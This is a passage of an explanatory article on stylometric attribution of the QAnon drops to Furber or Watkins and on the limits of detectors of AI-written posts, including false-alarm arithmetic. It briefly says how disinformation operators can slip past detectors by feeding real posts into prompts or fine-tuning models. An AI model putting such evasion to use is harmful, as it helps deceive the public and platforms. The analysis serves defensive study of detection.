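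The real author was on the list in every test, but the real Q may not be, so the 98 per cent figure is not the probability that Furber or Watkins wrote the drops. The drops are also full of clipped questions and military jargon that perhaps none of the candidates uses elsewhere. Gerald McMenamin, a forensic linguist, doubted that software could separate a writer's own habits from such an artificial voice. Two other experts the newspaper consulted found the work persuasive.

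The evidence against Watkins is stronger than that against Furber, who stood out only in the larger of the two text collections, which included his book about Q. The features that best distinguished Furber were swear words and racist insults when the book was left out, but mostly common words such as "he" and "had", which depend less on the subject, when it was included. The researchers therefore trust the larger collection more for Furber. That is reasonable, although a book about Q may also share some of Q's vocabulary.

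A Swiss company, OrphAnalytics, reached the same conclusion with a different method. Its white paper, *QAnon: Authorship Attribution in a Group of Six Suspects* (2022), describes a shift to a simpler style after Q moved from 4chan to 8chan, and suggests that Watkins may have taken over. The newspaper reports that the company's method is about 93 per cent accurate. However, the two teams shared their text samples, so an unsuitable sample or a missing suspect could have misled both.

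Events at the time are consistent with a takeover. In early 2018, whoever was posting as Q publicly asked Watkins to confirm that the posts still came from the original Q. Watkins immediately did, and Q announced that future drops would appear only on Watkins's site. Furber complained that someone had hijacked Q and that Watkins was complicit. Either an author who had lost control of his creation or a sincere believer who noticed the change in style might have said this.

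Furber didn't dispute that his writing resembled Q's, but he told the newspaper that Q had influenced his style: "We all started talking like him." The researchers replied that their samples included his tweets from the first days after Q appeared, when Q had had little time to influence him. Watkins said, "I am not Q." In a 2021 HBO documentary he briefly seemed to admit that he had written as Q, then laughed and denied it again.

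Neither study covers the drops from 2022, which are too short for a method that needs about 1,000 words. Language models could also make future attributions harder, because someone who uses one to write new drops from old ones may leave few of their own writing habits in the text.

### Whether a machine wrote a post

Some detectors of AI text measure how predictable each word is, since language models tend to choose likely words. Others learn from examples of human and machine writing. A short post contains little evidence for either kind to use, and *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), a review of the field, notes that detectors tend to do worse on short texts.

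*When Detection Fails* (2025) tested detectors on AI-written tweets, with each detector set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of human tweets. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased real tweets, a detector trained on examples caught 59 or 62 per cent of the results, depending on the prompt. Binoculars, which scores text by its predictability, caught about 1 per cent, no better than flagging tweets at random. The trained detector caught between 71 and 93 per cent of tweets by Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

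Detection depended heavily on the prompt. When the models received only a topic and no human tweet to imitate, the trained detector could detect all of their output. Anyone running a disinformation campaign can avoid this by including a few real posts in the prompt, as CSET did with Q drops in 2020. The study also describes its detectors as "idealized". A company seldom knows which model a campaign is using, and the operator may have trained it further on real posts to make its output sound more human.

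Even a fairly good detector would wrongly accuse many people. If 5 per cent of a million posts were machine-written, a detector with 60 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false alarm rate would catch 30,000 of them and miss 20,000. It would also wrongly flag 9,500 human posts, about a quarter of all the posts it flagged.

Tests of detectors also lag behind the models. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) criticises earlier work for testing detectors on single datasets under ideal conditions, but the five unfamiliar models it used to test its own detectors were open models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 13 billion parameters. It is therefore unclear how well detectors would do on short posts by the leading models of late 2026.

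Investigators have had more success with other traces, such as the files behind "American Patriot" and the leftover chatbot text in YouTube descriptions. A careful operator can delete these, but accounts that post the same material or change subject at the same time are harder to disguise, whether a person or an AI writes their posts.
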